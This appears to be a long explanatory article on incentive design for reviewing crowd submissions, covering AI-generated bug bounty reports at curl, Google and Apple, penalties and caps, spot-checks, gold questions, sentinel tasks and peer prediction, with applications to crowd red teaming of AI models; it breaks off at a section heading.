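Google's open-source bounty covers software that the company gives away, such as the programming language Go. Keverenge (2026) recounts in *Google praised AI for finding bugs* that Google complained in March 2026 of a surge in AI-generated reports. Some gave invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw. Others described real coding mistakes that had little effect on security.

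Google responded by dropping some of its lower rewards and requiring stronger proof for certain reports. For example, a reporter might first have to reproduce the flaw in Google's automated testing service or get the project to accept a fix, according to CSO Online (2026).

These rules were not enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves, though it still takes reports about their supply chain. Google attributed the change to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in early 2027. Meanwhile, it suggests that people apply to a separate programme that pays for security improvements.

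In the same month, Stenberg described the reports curl received as typically accurate. One possible reason for the difference is that Google still paid for reports and curl did not. But Google did not say how many of the invalid reports were fabricated and how many were trivial, and curl would also reject most of the trivial ones.

Apple kept its bounty open but limited how many unresolved reports each person can have, as Ticong (2026) describes in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*. Apple confirmed the limit to the *Financial Times* in August 2026 and noted that people still have to check every report, according to Chris's *Apple begrenzt Bugreports* (2026). The limit also delayed genuine findings. The security firm Bynario said the limit had held up dozens of its reports, and TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* describes a real macOS exploit worth $200,000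 as lost among invalid reports.

### What higher rewards bought Google

Raising bounties might encourage more low-effort reports. The best evidence on the effects of higher bounties comes from Google's main bounty programme, which in July 2024 raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the least sensitive services stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 confirmed vulnerabilities reported by 487 people.

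Google received about 13 more vulnerabilities a month after the increase (95% confidence interval 4 to 22), an implied rise from about 37 to 50. Wang and colleagues express the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of vulnerabilities divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 would mean that doubling the payment doubled the number found.

| Type of vulnerability | Found per month before | Found per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
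|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 37 | About 50 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| In the most sensitive services | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| With exceptionally good reports | 1.50 | 5.66 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |

The elasticity of 7.24 is less precise than it looks, because it is based on six vulnerabilities before the change and 20 after it. The overall figure of 0.21 is hard to interpret because average payments depend on which flaws people find as well as on posted prices. In two other Google programmes that did not change their prices, the average payment rose by 76%.

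Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud services in October 2024, which may have drawn attention to the programme. When Wang and colleagues left out cloud vulnerabilities, the overall increase disappeared but the increase in the most valuable kinds remained, so the second finding is more convincing than the first.

Existing participants shifted towards the more valuable flaws. The number of newcomers barely changed, but a small group of them was unusually productive. This suggests that an organiser can get better findings by raising only the top rewards, which is roughly what Google did.

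However, Wang and colleagues counted only confirmed vulnerabilities and removed duplicates, so their study doesn't show how many invalid reports the higher rewards attracted or how much it cost to review them. The data also end in 2024, before the flood of AI-written reports. Google has since cut its Chrome payouts and raised those for Android, where it now favours flaws that are harder for AI tools to detect, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*.

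### How a penalty changes the decision to submit

Without a penalty, as in the earlier example, a report that costs $1 to write is worth sending for a $50 bounty whenever its chance of acceptance exceeds 2%. Now suppose that the sender loses an amount *F* if validators reject the report. With a bounty of *B*, a writing cost of *c* and a probability of acceptance of *a*, the average gain is

*aB* − (1 − *a*)*F* − *c*.

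This is positive only when

*a* > (*c* + *F*) / (*B* + *F*).

A $10 penalty therefore raises the threshold from 2% to 11/60, or about 18%. If validators wrongly accept one worthless report in ten, sending one earns $4 on average without the penalty and loses $5 with it. For a good report with a 90% chance of acceptance, the penalty reduces the expected gain by only $1.

The same penalty has much less effect when bounties are large. The table shows the lowest chance of acceptance at which a $1 report is worth sending.

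| Penalty | $50 bounty | $500 bounty | $2,500 bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| $10 | 18% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| $50 | 51% | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| $100 | 67% | 17% | 3.9% |

The curl project used to pay $2,500 for a medium-severity flaw. If a report cost $1 to produce, someone could break even with only one in 2,500 accepted. To discourage reports with less than a 15% chance of acceptance, curl would have needed to charge a penalty of about $440 for each rejected report.

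The formula uses the sender's own estimate of *a*, which may be badly wrong. If a chatbot convinces someone that a worthless report has a 90% chance of success, that person expects to gain $43 even with the $10 penalty, and will send it. The penalty may teach them to be more careful next time, but only after the validators have read the first report.

Penalties also discourage honest reports of unfamiliar problems. Suppose a red teamer notices a new kind of harm and thinks validators have a 15% chance of recognising it. On average, reporting it would earn $6.50 without the penalty but lose $2 with it.

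### Whom deposits, reputation scores and caps deter

An organiser usually cannot fine people, but it can ask for a refundable deposit, lower a person's reputation score, limit how many reports each person submits or stop paying altogether. The entries below are mostly inferred from the incentives, since none of the changes at curl, Google or Apple was a controlled experiment.

| Measure | People who send junk in bulk | Sincere people who are mistaken | Established researchers | Honest newcomers |
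|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Strong deterrent | Weak until they lose one | Weak | Strong if they are unsure or short of money |
| Reputation score | Weak if new accounts are free | Weak | Strong | Weak, unless they need a minimum score |
| Cap on open reports | Strong if new accounts are hard to get | Weak | Strong if they find many flaws | Weak |
| No reward | Strong | Weak | Strong if they do it for a living | Depends on their motives |

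Deposits come closest to the penalty in the formula, because people who pay in advance have something to lose. Stenberg considered one in 2025 but thought it would be hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for handling the money. A deposit also gives the organiser a reason to be too strict. An organiser that keeps a $10 deposit from each rejected report is $60 better off rejecting a finding that would earn a $50 reward than accepting it. Giving forfeited deposits to charity would reduce that difference to $50.

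HackerOne lowers people's reputation when a project closes their report as not applicable. But people can open a new account, so the loss can't be worth more than the effort of starting again. If a new account takes $1 worth of effort, *F* is at most $1, and the threshold for a $50 bounty rises only from 2% to 4%. Experienced researchers have the most to lose, but they probably send the fewest worthless reports. An organiser could instead require a minimum score, but that would exclude newcomers.

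A cap on open reports leaves the threshold at 2% but limits how often each person can submit. If each person can have three open reports and a review takes ten days, nobody can send more than about nine a month. Slower reviews tighten the cap, so honest researchers wait longer when the organiser is struggling with junk. The cap hardly affects a newcomer with one finding, but a firm with dozens of genuine findings has to choose which to send first. curl similarly limits each person to two open code contributions, whether or not they used AI.

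Ending rewards removes the financial reason to send junk, but also the reason for professionals to spend weeks on a difficult search. Stenberg expected to lose some skilled researchers this way. In the Google study, raising rewards seems to have increased the most valuable findings the most. Those findings may also be the first to disappear when rewards end, though the study didn't test that. People may keep sending reports for other reasons. curl offers no rewards under its current vulnerability disclosure policy, yet reports arrived faster in 2026 than they ever had while it was paying.

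Demanding more proof raises *c* instead of *F*. It is most effective against fabricated reports, since nobody can demonstrate a crash that does not happen. But proof that a bug exists doesn't show whether the bug matters, and Stenberg notes that producing a working demonstration, once a difficult part of the job, now takes "a prompt or two".

### How AI red teaming differs

When the organiser of a red-teaming platform runs the model, logs make outputs hard to invent, as they did at DEF CON, and a validator can check whether a reported output occurred without spending hours on it. Google takes a similar approach to complaints about content from its AI products. According to SecurityWeek, it asks people to report the content inside the product, with details of the model and context.

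Logging an output does not settle how serious it is. Crowd red teaming is therefore more like curl's situation in late 2026, when most reports described something real, than its situation in 2025. Software developers can often resolve a dispute by checking whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. There is no comparable test for whether a chatbot's half-helpful answer to a dangerous question is harmful, so a rejection may reflect only one validator's opinion.

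A red-teaming organiser has some advantages over a software project like curl in imposing penalties. Anyone can download curl's code and search it with AI tools, but red teamers need the organiser's permission to use a hosted model, so the organiser can check identities and limit attempts. It can also deduct penalties from bonuses a red teamer has already earned, so it doesn't have to ask newcomers for a deposit.

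The organiser could protect honest reports of doubtful cases by charging the penalty only when every validator rejects a submission. Suppose three validators judge independently, and each has a 40% chance of accepting a borderline submission and a 10% chance of accepting a worthless one. All three would reject the borderline submission 22% of the time and the worthless one 73% of the time. A $10 penalty would cost the sender about $2.20 on average for the borderline submission and $7.30 for the worthless one.

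## Spot-checking: peer grading, gold questions and planted errors

A penalty for rejected submissions works only if validators read the submissions, and a validator who earns the same for every verdict can save time by guessing. An organiser can discourage guessing with spot-checks, in which a trusted expert judges a random share of the same items and the validator's pay depends on how the two judgements compare. University teachers face the same problem when students grade one another's essays, and one course has published detailed results.

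### How teaching assistants checked student graders

*Mechanical TA* (Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown, 2015) describes a computer science course at the University of British Columbia in which about 70 students wrote a short essay almost every week. The teaching assistants did not have time to grade them all, so three classmates graded each essay anonymously, and the essay received the median of their grades.

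Every student began as a supervised grader. A teaching assistant regraded each essay these students graded, and only the assistant's grade counted. The assistant also marked the quality of the students' reviews. Students whose reviews were good enough became independent graders, whose grades counted. They got full marks for any review that an assistant didn't check.

The software chose some essays for checking at random, along with every essay graded 80% or more, so that students couldn't avoid the work by giving everyone a high grade. An assistant who found a poor review could also mark the same student's earlier reviews, so a student who had been careless for weeks had more to lose from a single check. Students could appeal against a grade by explaining in 100 words why it was unfair.

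In 2011, the course promoted students to independent grading too easily, and many later had to go back to supervision. It raised the standard in 2012. In 2013, it kept that standard but added practice essays with known grades and a more detailed grading guide. Nearly a third of the students became independent after one assignment, and the rest did by the end of the course. Only one went back to supervision.

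Students' grades for the practice essays moved closer to the known grades by an average of 0.085 points per essay, on a 20-point scale. Wright and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 4%, but it is only 0.4% of the scale. Exam marks were clearly higher in 2013 than in the two earlier years. The practice essays and the new guide were introduced together, so either could have raised the marks, or the class may have been stronger.

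Independent graders wrote clearly better reviews than supervised ones, so the promotion test seems to have picked out the better graders. This doesn't show that spot checks made anyone more careful. Supervised students did worse even though they knew an assistant would mark every review they wrote, and the course never compared different checking rates.

*Mechanical TA 2* (Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown, 2024) describes a later version of the system, used in four classes of 118 to 194 students. Assistants checked between 474 and 934 essays per class. With 11 assignments, the largest class could have produced at most 2,134 essays, so the assistants checked at least 22% of the essays in every class. They focused on essays with suspiciously high grades or large disagreements between graders, and on the work of supervised graders.

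Even when high grades are checked, a lazy student can give every essay roughly the average grade. In the last two of these classes, the software also estimated how often each student did this without considering the essay. Students who graded this way received a lower mark for their grading.

### How many items to check

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) derives the lowest checking rate that makes it worthwhile for workers to take care. As with Mechanical TA's independent graders, a worker gets a fixed reward *W* for each unchecked item. For a checked item, the reward depends on the expert's judgement and averages *H* if the worker takes care and *L* if not. Taking care requires effort *c*.

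If the organiser checks a share *p* of the items, a careful worker gains *pH* + (1 − *p*)*W* − *c* per item on average, and a careless one gains *pL* + (1 − *p*)*W*. The fixed reward is the same in both cases and cancels out. Care therefore pays when

*p* ≥ *c* / (*H* − *L*).

If care costs $0.07 and raises the expected reward for a checked item from 0 to $0.35, the organiser has to check 20% of items. Care is then a dominant strategy, because nobody's pay depends on what other workers do. (Paying for agreement between workers on the unchecked items would not lower the required rate under any of the schemes that Gao and colleagues examined.)

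*L* is the expected reward from the best careless strategy, which may earn more than guessing. A student can glance at an essay's length and spelling, and a validator can look for an apology at the start of a chatbot's reply. If such a shortcut earns $0.15 on average, care adds only $0.20, and the required checking rate rises to 35%. If care costs more than it adds to the reward, even checking everything won't make it worthwhile.

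Organisers can also raise the reward and check less. If care adds $0.70 instead of $0.35 to the reward for a checked item, checking 10% of items is enough. A careful worker still earns an average of 7 cents per item from the checks, but if each check costs $5 of an expert's time, checking costs $0.50 per item instead of $1.00. Gao and colleagues try only to minimise checks, because they have in mind rewards that cost the organiser nothing, such as grades and badges.

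Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in a short version of their later journal article, suggest varying the chance that an item is checked according to what workers report. The course in British Columbia already did this by checking every high grade. A red-teaming organiser could similarly check more of the submissions on which validators disagree.

### Why rare checks with large penalties fail

In theory, fines would make rare checks even cheaper. If a check always exposed carelessness, a 1% chance of a $7 fine would cancel out the 7 cents that a careless worker saves. Careful workers would never pay the fine, so the organiser would need neither many checks nor large bonuses. But limited liability rules out such fines on crowdwork platforms, as Shah and Zhou (2014) note in *Double or Nothing*.

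If an item pays 10 cents, withholding that payment deters carelessness only when the organiser checks at least 70% of items (0.07/0.10). Threatening a $7 penalty doesn't help if the worker has only 10 cents to lose.

The organiser can raise the stake by paying for a batch at a time. Suppose a batch of 50 items pays $5, and a single failed check forfeits all of it. A worker who is careless on the whole batch saves $3.50 worth of effort, so carelessness stops being profitable once the chance of getting caught reaches 70%. A checking rate of 2.4% is enough, since 1 − 0.976⁵⁰ is about 70%.

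However, this assumes that checking careless work always exposes it. If only 5% of submissions are genuine successes, a validator who rejects everything unread is wrong about only one item in 20. The organiser would then have to check 48% of items to have the same chance of catching that validator. Careful people also make mistakes, and one mistake on a checked item would cost them the whole $5.

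### Why paying for agreement with the expert is not enough

When few submissions are genuine, paying validators for agreeing with the expert can reward people who read nothing, even without penalties. If 5% are genuine, someone who always answers "no" agrees with the expert 95% of the time. A careful validator who is right about 85% of submissions, whether genuine or not, agrees only 85% of the time and would earn less.

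Gao and colleagues use a reward that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The worker gains a point for agreeing with the expert on the checked item. To account for chance, the organiser then compares the worker's answer on another item with the expert's answer on an unrelated item, and deducts a point if they match.

| | Agreement with the expert | Agreement by chance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
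| Always "no", 5% genuine | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Careful, 5% genuine | 85% | 78.35% | 0.0665 |
| Always "no", 50% genuine | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Careful, 50% genuine | 85% | 50% | 0.35 |

Always giving the same answer now earns nothing on average, and neither does answering at random. In general, if *r* is the base rate, *h* is the share of genuine successes that the validator accepts and *f* is the share of failures that the validator wrongly accepts, the average score is

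2*r*(1 − *r*)(*h* − *f*).

With the correction, care earns more than carelessness before counting effort, but the difference is small when few submissions are genuine. At $1 a point, care adds 35 cents per checked item when half the submissions are genuine, so checking 20% of items is enough to cover the 7 cents of effort, as in the earlier example. When 5% are genuine, care adds only 6.65 cents, so even checking every item would not cover the effort. For a 20% checking rate to be enough again, the organiser would have to pay about $5.26 a point.

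Some individual scores are negative, and the organiser cannot charge workers for them. Adding enough base pay to cover the worst score solves this without changing the required checking rate, but careless workers also receive it.

### Gold questions and "double or nothing"

Organisers can avoid the low base rate by choosing the items they check. A gold question is an item whose answer the organiser already knows. Organisers place gold questions at random among the other items so that workers cannot identify them. If half the gold questions are genuine successes, a worker who always answers "no" will be right on only half of them. *Mechanical TA 2* can similarly mix essays with known grades into students' ordinary work.

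Shah and Zhou designed a payment rule for gold questions that gives workers a reason to skip a question when they are unsure. In their example, a task contains three gold questions and pays up to 80 cents. The reward starts at 10 cents and doubles for each gold question the worker answers correctly. Skipping one leaves the reward unchanged, but a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

| Result on the three gold questions | Payment |
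|---|---|
| Three correct | 80 cents |
| Two correct, one skipped | 40 cents |
| One correct, two skipped | 20 cents |
| All skipped | 10 cents |
| Any wrong | 0 |

Answering a question multiplies a worker's expected payment by 1.2 (0.6 × 2) if the worker is 60% sure of the answer, but by 0.8 if the worker is 40% sure, so skipping pays more in the second case. For example, a worker who is 90%, 70% and 40% sure of the three answers can expect about 25 cents by skipping the last question and about 20 cents by answering all three.

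To get people to answer only when their confidence exceeds some other threshold *T*, an organiser multiplies the reward by 1/*T* for each correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, *T* has to be above one half, because the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right. With *T* at three quarters and the same 80-cent maximum, the reward starts at about 34 cents, and someone who skips every question earns that amount.

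Shah and Zhou prove that this is the only rule that gives workers the right incentive to answer or skip and pays the minimum when they get every gold question they attempt wrong. No other rule with the right incentive pays random guessers less. With three gold questions, two options per question and a maximum of 80 cents, a guesser earns 10 cents on average, compared with 40 cents under a rule that adds up separate rewards for each gold question. But no rule with the right incentive can pay nothing to someone who skips everything.

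The proof assumes that every question has one right answer, that workers know how sure they are and try to maximise their average pay, and that their confidence in one answer is independent of their confidence in the others. It takes that confidence as given, so it does not show that workers will do the work needed to become more confident. The gold questions still have to be balanced. If only 5% of them were genuine successes, someone who always answered "no" would expect to earn 69 of the 80 cents.

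With balanced gold questions, all-or-nothing pay can make careful work cheaper to encourage. Suppose every worker must answer 15 yes-or-no questions, three of them gold, and judging all 15 carefully takes $1.05 worth of effort. Careful workers are right 85% of the time. If each correct gold answer pays $1, a careful worker earns $2.55 on average and a guesser earns $1.50, a difference that just covers the effort. Paying $2.15 only when all three gold answers are correct creates the same difference, but the careful worker averages $1.32 and the guesser $0.27. However, 39% of careful workers would earn nothing.

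Shah and Zhou tested their rule in nine experiments on Mechanical Turk, with tasks ranging from recognising the Golden Gate Bridge to transcribing speech. In each experiment, 35 workers earned a fixed amount per correct answer, 35 were paid under double or nothing, and 35 were paid under a version that also asked how confident they were. The error rate on attempted questions was much lower under both new rules, and the total cost was usually similar or lower.

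Skipping leaves fewer answers, so Shah and Zhou also compared majority votes of three to eleven workers. These votes usually had fewer errors under the skipping rule, often less than half as many. According to slides about the project, errors fell by 75% in the bridge task, 60% in dog breeds and 50% in text transcription.

The group with fixed pay had no option to skip, so the experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule and how much from the "I'm not sure" button. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They didn't expect workers to understand the rule fully after a few tasks, and they didn't expect moderate changes in the payments to affect the results much.

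### What happens when workers can copy an AI

Gold questions catch workers who guess, but a worker today may have access to an AI model that is nearly always right. A worker who copied the best automatic validator in Wan and colleagues' comparison would nearly always agree with the human annotator but still miss almost a fifth of the real successes.

Copying the AI's answers raises *L* almost to *H* in the formula for the checking rate. Subtracting chance agreement does not help, because the AI's answers do depend on the items. Gao and colleagues recognise that if a signal that took no effort to get matched the truth perfectly, no amount of checking would persuade anyone to make an effort, and the organiser would not want them to. The difficult case is an AI that makes rare but important mistakes.

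Yin, Su and Li (2026) analyse this case in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. An AI suggests an answer that is wrong with probability *m*. The worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which costs *c*(*e*) and catches an AI mistake with probability *q*(*e*). The submitted answer is wrong only if the AI makes a mistake and the worker misses it, so its accuracy is 1 − *m*(1 − *q*(*e*)).

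Their first theorem covers pay that rises linearly with the number of correct answers, such as a fixed amount for each one. If workers care only about their average pay, sustaining a given minimum effort requires an expected payment of at least *C*/*m*, where *m* is the AI's error rate and *C* depends on that effort. For example, if care costs 7 cents and catches 70% of AI mistakes, it raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.7*m*. The payment per correct answer must then be at least $0.07/(0.7*m*), or $0.10/*m*, which is $1 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and $100 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

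Nearly all of this money rewards answers that would have been right anyway. Checking only a random sample doesn't help, because an organiser who checks a fifth of the answers has to pay five times as much for each one found correct.

The second theorem allows any payment rule that depends on which answers are correct and never pays less for an additional correct one. This includes gold questions, spot checks and bonuses for reaching a target accuracy. The expected payment must be at least

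*μ*⁻¹(*C* log(1/*m*)),

where *μ* describes how much workers value different amounts of money, and *μ*⁻¹ converts that value back into money. For workers who value every dollar equally, the minimum grows with the logarithm of 1/*m*. This is much slower than in the first theorem but still has no upper limit.

The logarithm appears because effort changes accuracy less and less as the AI improves. To keep workers trying, the value of their pay has to rise by a fixed amount as accuracy goes from 90% to 99%, by the same amount from 99% to 99.9%, and so on, so it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

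However, the proof requires one payment rule to work at every AI error rate. An organiser who knows the error rate can do better with large batches. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a copier will get all 100 answers in a batch right 37% of the time, compared with 74% for someone who catches 70% of the mistakes. A prize of about $18.70 for a perfect batch would cover the $7 of effort and cost the organiser about 14 cents per item on average. With an error rate of 0.1%, a batch of 1,000 items would also cost about 14 cents per item.

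The organiser can therefore enlarge the batch instead of raising pay per item, but would then have to know the right answer to every item, which would leave no reason to hire the worker. A quarter of careful workers would also earn nothing, even after judging 1,000 items.

### Sentinel tasks

Yin and colleagues propose to plant mistakes. In a random share *ρ* of tasks, called sentinel tasks, the organiser deliberately shows the worker a wrong AI suggestion and pays a bonus *b* for correcting it. Anyone who copies the AI fails every sentinel, however accurate the AI is on the other tasks. (An organiser could also plant flaws in a model to test red teamers.)

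This makes the checking-rate formula work again. On a sentinel with a $1 bonus, copying earns nothing, while checking carefully enough to catch 70% of mistakes earns $0.70 on average. If careful checking costs 7 cents per item, sentinels must make up 0.07/0.70, or 10%, of the items. The table compares this with paying for every correct answer.

| AI error rate | Payment needed per correct answer | Bonus needed per corrected sentinel (10% sentinels) | Average sentinel bonus per item |
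|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 | $1 | $0.07 |
| 1% | $10 | $1 | $0.07 |
| 0.1% | $100 | $1 | $0.07 |

The organiser also has to pay for making the sentinels. Workers need some base pay, because a 7-cent bonus only just covers their effort.

When workers can choose how much effort to make, they add effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Yin and colleagues express this as

*ρμ*(*b*)*q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*),

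where *q*′ is the extra chance of catching a mistake per unit of effort and *c*′ is the extra cost. The AI's error rate does not appear in the condition. Their theorem promises some minimum effort above zero, but that requires a bonus large enough to make the first bit of effort worthwhile. With no bonus, for instance, workers would simply copy.

The condition is easy to solve if *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2. Then *q*′ is 1 and *c*′ is *e*, so the best effort is *e* = *ρμ*(*b*), up to the maximum of 1. If workers value every unit of money equally, 10% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is 5 units, the best effort is 0.5 and workers catch half of the AI's mistakes. The bonus costs the organiser an average of 0.25 units per task (0.1 × 5 × 0.5), twice the worker's effort cost of 0.125. Doubling the share of sentinels and halving the bonus would produce the same effort.

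Yin and colleagues also combined sentinels with a method for choosing which items people should label. In simulations, this reached the same statistical precision as the alternatives for about 80% less money on survey data and 70% less on protein data. But the simulated workers chose their effort according to the model, so the savings depend on real people responding similarly. The method still did better than the alternatives in a further test where the simulated workers put in only 25–75% of the predicted effort.

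### When workers recognise the sentinels

Sentinels only work if workers can't spot them without doing the task. A worker's effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel, so this probability replaces *ρ* in the condition for effort. If workers can identify every sentinel at a glance, they have no reason to make an effort on the other tasks.

Effort also falls sharply when workers recognise only some of the sentinels. Suppose that, in the example with 10% sentinels and a bonus of 5, workers immediately recognise 80% of the sentinels. Of every 100 tasks, 2 are unrecognised sentinels and 90 are ordinary, so a task that looks ordinary has a 2.2% chance of being a sentinel. Effort on such tasks falls from 0.5 to 0.11.

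The organiser would see workers correct about 82% of all sentinels, up from 50%, because they make a full effort on the ones they recognise, where they know a bonus is available. But they would catch only 11% of the AI's real mistakes.

Yin and colleagues tested a much milder case, in which workers thought an ordinary task was 80% as likely to be a sentinel as it would be if they couldn't tell sentinels from ordinary tasks. Their method did somewhat worse than before but still beat the alternatives.

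They suggest two ways of making sentinels. An organiser can alter correct AI suggestions, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce mistakes that look unnatural. Or the organiser can reuse real AI mistakes that people have corrected. These look natural, but the supply is limited, and people who have seen them may remember them or tell others. They may also be easier to spot than the mistakes that slipped through, since somebody has already caught them.

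An unnatural planted error matters less if workers still have to read carefully to find it. In proofreading, for example, most of the effort goes into finding errors, since correcting them is usually quick. When the planted error is a changed number, a careful worker may reasonably accept a small change, but a large one makes it obvious that the error was planted.

An organiser can test whether workers recognise sentinels by having an expert check some ordinary tasks and comparing how often workers correct real AI mistakes with how often they correct sentinels. This is expensive when the AI rarely makes mistakes. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the expert has to check about 1,000 ordinary tasks to find ten real mistakes.

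## Peer prediction: paying raters by comparing them with each other

Spot checks, gold questions and sentinels all need an expert who knows the right answers, but peer prediction does not. It pays people based on a statistical comparison of their reports with other people's, on the theory that two people who both examined an item will agree about it more often than two who guessed. If this worked reliably, an organiser could pay validators for taking care without having an expert check any submissions.

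### Treating a report as a prediction

The simplest rule is to pay two raters whenever they give the same answer, but it fails when one answer is rare. Suppose 5% of submissions are genuine successes, and careful validators judge both genuine and bad submissions correctly 90% of the time. Most submissions that look genuine to one validator are then bad, so a second careful validator would accept only 36% of the submissions that look genuine to the first. A validator who wants to match the other should therefore reject even the submissions that look genuine.

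*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced peer prediction, a better rule that treats each report as a prediction about someone else's report. In the example, the organiser translates "accept" into a 36% chance that the next validator will accept, and "reject" into a 10% chance. The organiser then pays for the prediction's accuracy using a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays people the most on average when the stated probability is the one they believe. An honest report produces the probability the validator believes, so honesty pays best if the other validator is honest too. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), this was the first rule to make honesty an equilibrium without checking the answers.

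The rule can pay validators more if they don't read the submissions. Suppose half of all submissions are genuine, so "accept" becomes a prediction of 82% and "reject" a prediction of 18%. The organiser pays $1 minus the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the second validator accepts and 0 otherwise. An honest validator paired with another honest one earns 85 cents on average, and one who reports the opposite earns 44 cents. But two validators who accept everything earn 97 cents each, and neither would gain by changing alone. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports contain no information about the submissions.

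The organiser also has to know the base rate and the validators' accuracy in advance to calculate the probabilities. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to avoid this requirement. The organiser can ask raters what they expect others to say, or compare the raters' answers on many items.

Drazen Prelec took the first route in his Bayesian truth serum (2004). Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. People earn more if their answer is more common than the crowd predicted, and they earn extra for accurate predictions. With the same validators and a 5% base rate, 90% of a large crowd would accept a genuine submission, but the average prediction would be about 33%. For a bad submission, 10% would accept and the average prediction would be 13%, so "accept" is more common than predicted only when it is right.

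The theory behind Prelec's rule requires a very large crowd for every item, which an organiser with three validators per submission does not have. Later versions work with a few people, but Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) point out in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that one of these versions pays the most when everybody gives the same answer. Asking raters for predictions also makes the task harder, and people are bad at reasoning about probabilities.

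### Rewarding agreement on one item and subtracting it across items

Dasgupta and Ghosh took the second route. Their rule needs only yes-or-no answers from two raters on at least three items. Suppose two validators both judge submissions A, B and C:

1. The organiser picks one submission at random, say A, without telling the validators which. If their verdicts on A match, each gains a point.
2. The organiser compares the first validator's verdict on B with the second validator's verdict on C. If these match, each loses a point.

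Two raters who accept everything match on A, but one's answer on B also matches the other's on C, so they score zero. Raters who answer at random also score zero on average, however often they accept. Gao and colleagues adapted this method into the chance-corrected reward for agreeing with an expert, which puts the expert in place of the second rater.

Two careful validators who are each right 90% of the time give the same verdict on a submission when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If half the submissions are genuine, each validator accepts half of all submissions, so their verdicts on different submissions match 50% of the time. Their average score is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32.

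If only 5% are genuine, each validator accepts 14% of submissions. Their verdicts on different submissions now match 75.92% of the time (0.14² + 0.86²), mostly because both say no. The average score drops to 0.0608, although the validators are as careful and as accurate as before. For a base rate *r*, it is

2*r*(1 − *r*)(0.8)².

The 0.8 is the difference between the 90% of genuine submissions and the 10% of bad ones that each validator accepts. It appears twice because both validators make mistakes. (Dasgupta and Ghosh's simplified formula omits the factor of 2, but the longer expression they derive it from is correct.) The last column of the table shows what a point must be worth for the average score to cover 7 cents of effort.

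| Base rate | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across items | Average score | Value of a point needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.32 | $0.22 |
| 20% | 82% | 61.5% | 0.20 | $0.34 |
| 5% | 82% | 75.9% | 0.06 | $1.15 |
| 1% | 82% | 80.7% | 0.01 | $5.52 |

Careful work therefore earns very little when real violations are rare, as they usually are in tests of a well-defended model. Base pay again has to cover the negative scores, and Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score. At a 5% base rate, a rater who rejects every item without reading it would then earn $1.15 per item, and a careful rater would earn $1.22.

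Luck also matters more when the base rate is low. If each of 100 scores comes from separate items, a validator who always says no will outscore a careful one about 21% of the time at a 5% base rate, but less than 0.1% of the time at 50%. At the 5% rate, a competition that pays by rank would often reward the wrong validator.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that it is an equilibrium for everyone to take care, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more. This is weaker than making care a dominant strategy. A careful validator whose partner guesses scores zero on average, so whether effort is worthwhile depends on what the partner does.

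### Answers on a scale

Validators often have more than two options. For example, they might rate a chatbot's reply to a dangerous request as a refusal, partial help or full help. Suppose two careful validators rate the same reply as follows.

| | Second says refusal | Second says partial help | Second says full help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First says refusal | 50% | 8% | 2% |
| First says partial help | 8% | 10% | 7% |
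| First says full help | 2% | 7% | 6% |

If only identical ratings count as agreement, honest validators score 0.215 on average. They could raise this to 0.28 by saying "partial help" whenever they mean "full help", because their ratings would match more often. The organiser would then never hear of the worst failures.

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, removed this temptation with a rule called correlated agreement. Two ratings count as agreeing if they occur together more often on the same item than on different items. For ratings *i* and *j*, the organiser calculates

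Δ*ᵢⱼ* = P(*i* and *j* on the same item) − P(*i*)P(*j*)

and treats the pair as a match if the result is positive. "Partial help" and "full help" occur together in that order on 7% of replies, compared with 3.75% if the two ratings were unrelated, so they count as a match. Honest validators now score 0.28, and no other strategy pays more. Anyone whose answers don't depend on the item still scores zero.

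But the new rule doesn't reward validators for telling partial and full help apart. Someone who calls every failure "partial help" scores the same 0.28. The organiser also has to know which ratings tend to occur together, or estimate this from a large number of reports.

Such scales are common. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments on 104 questions from 17 online courses. Counting only identical grades as agreement was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

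### What people did when researchers tried it

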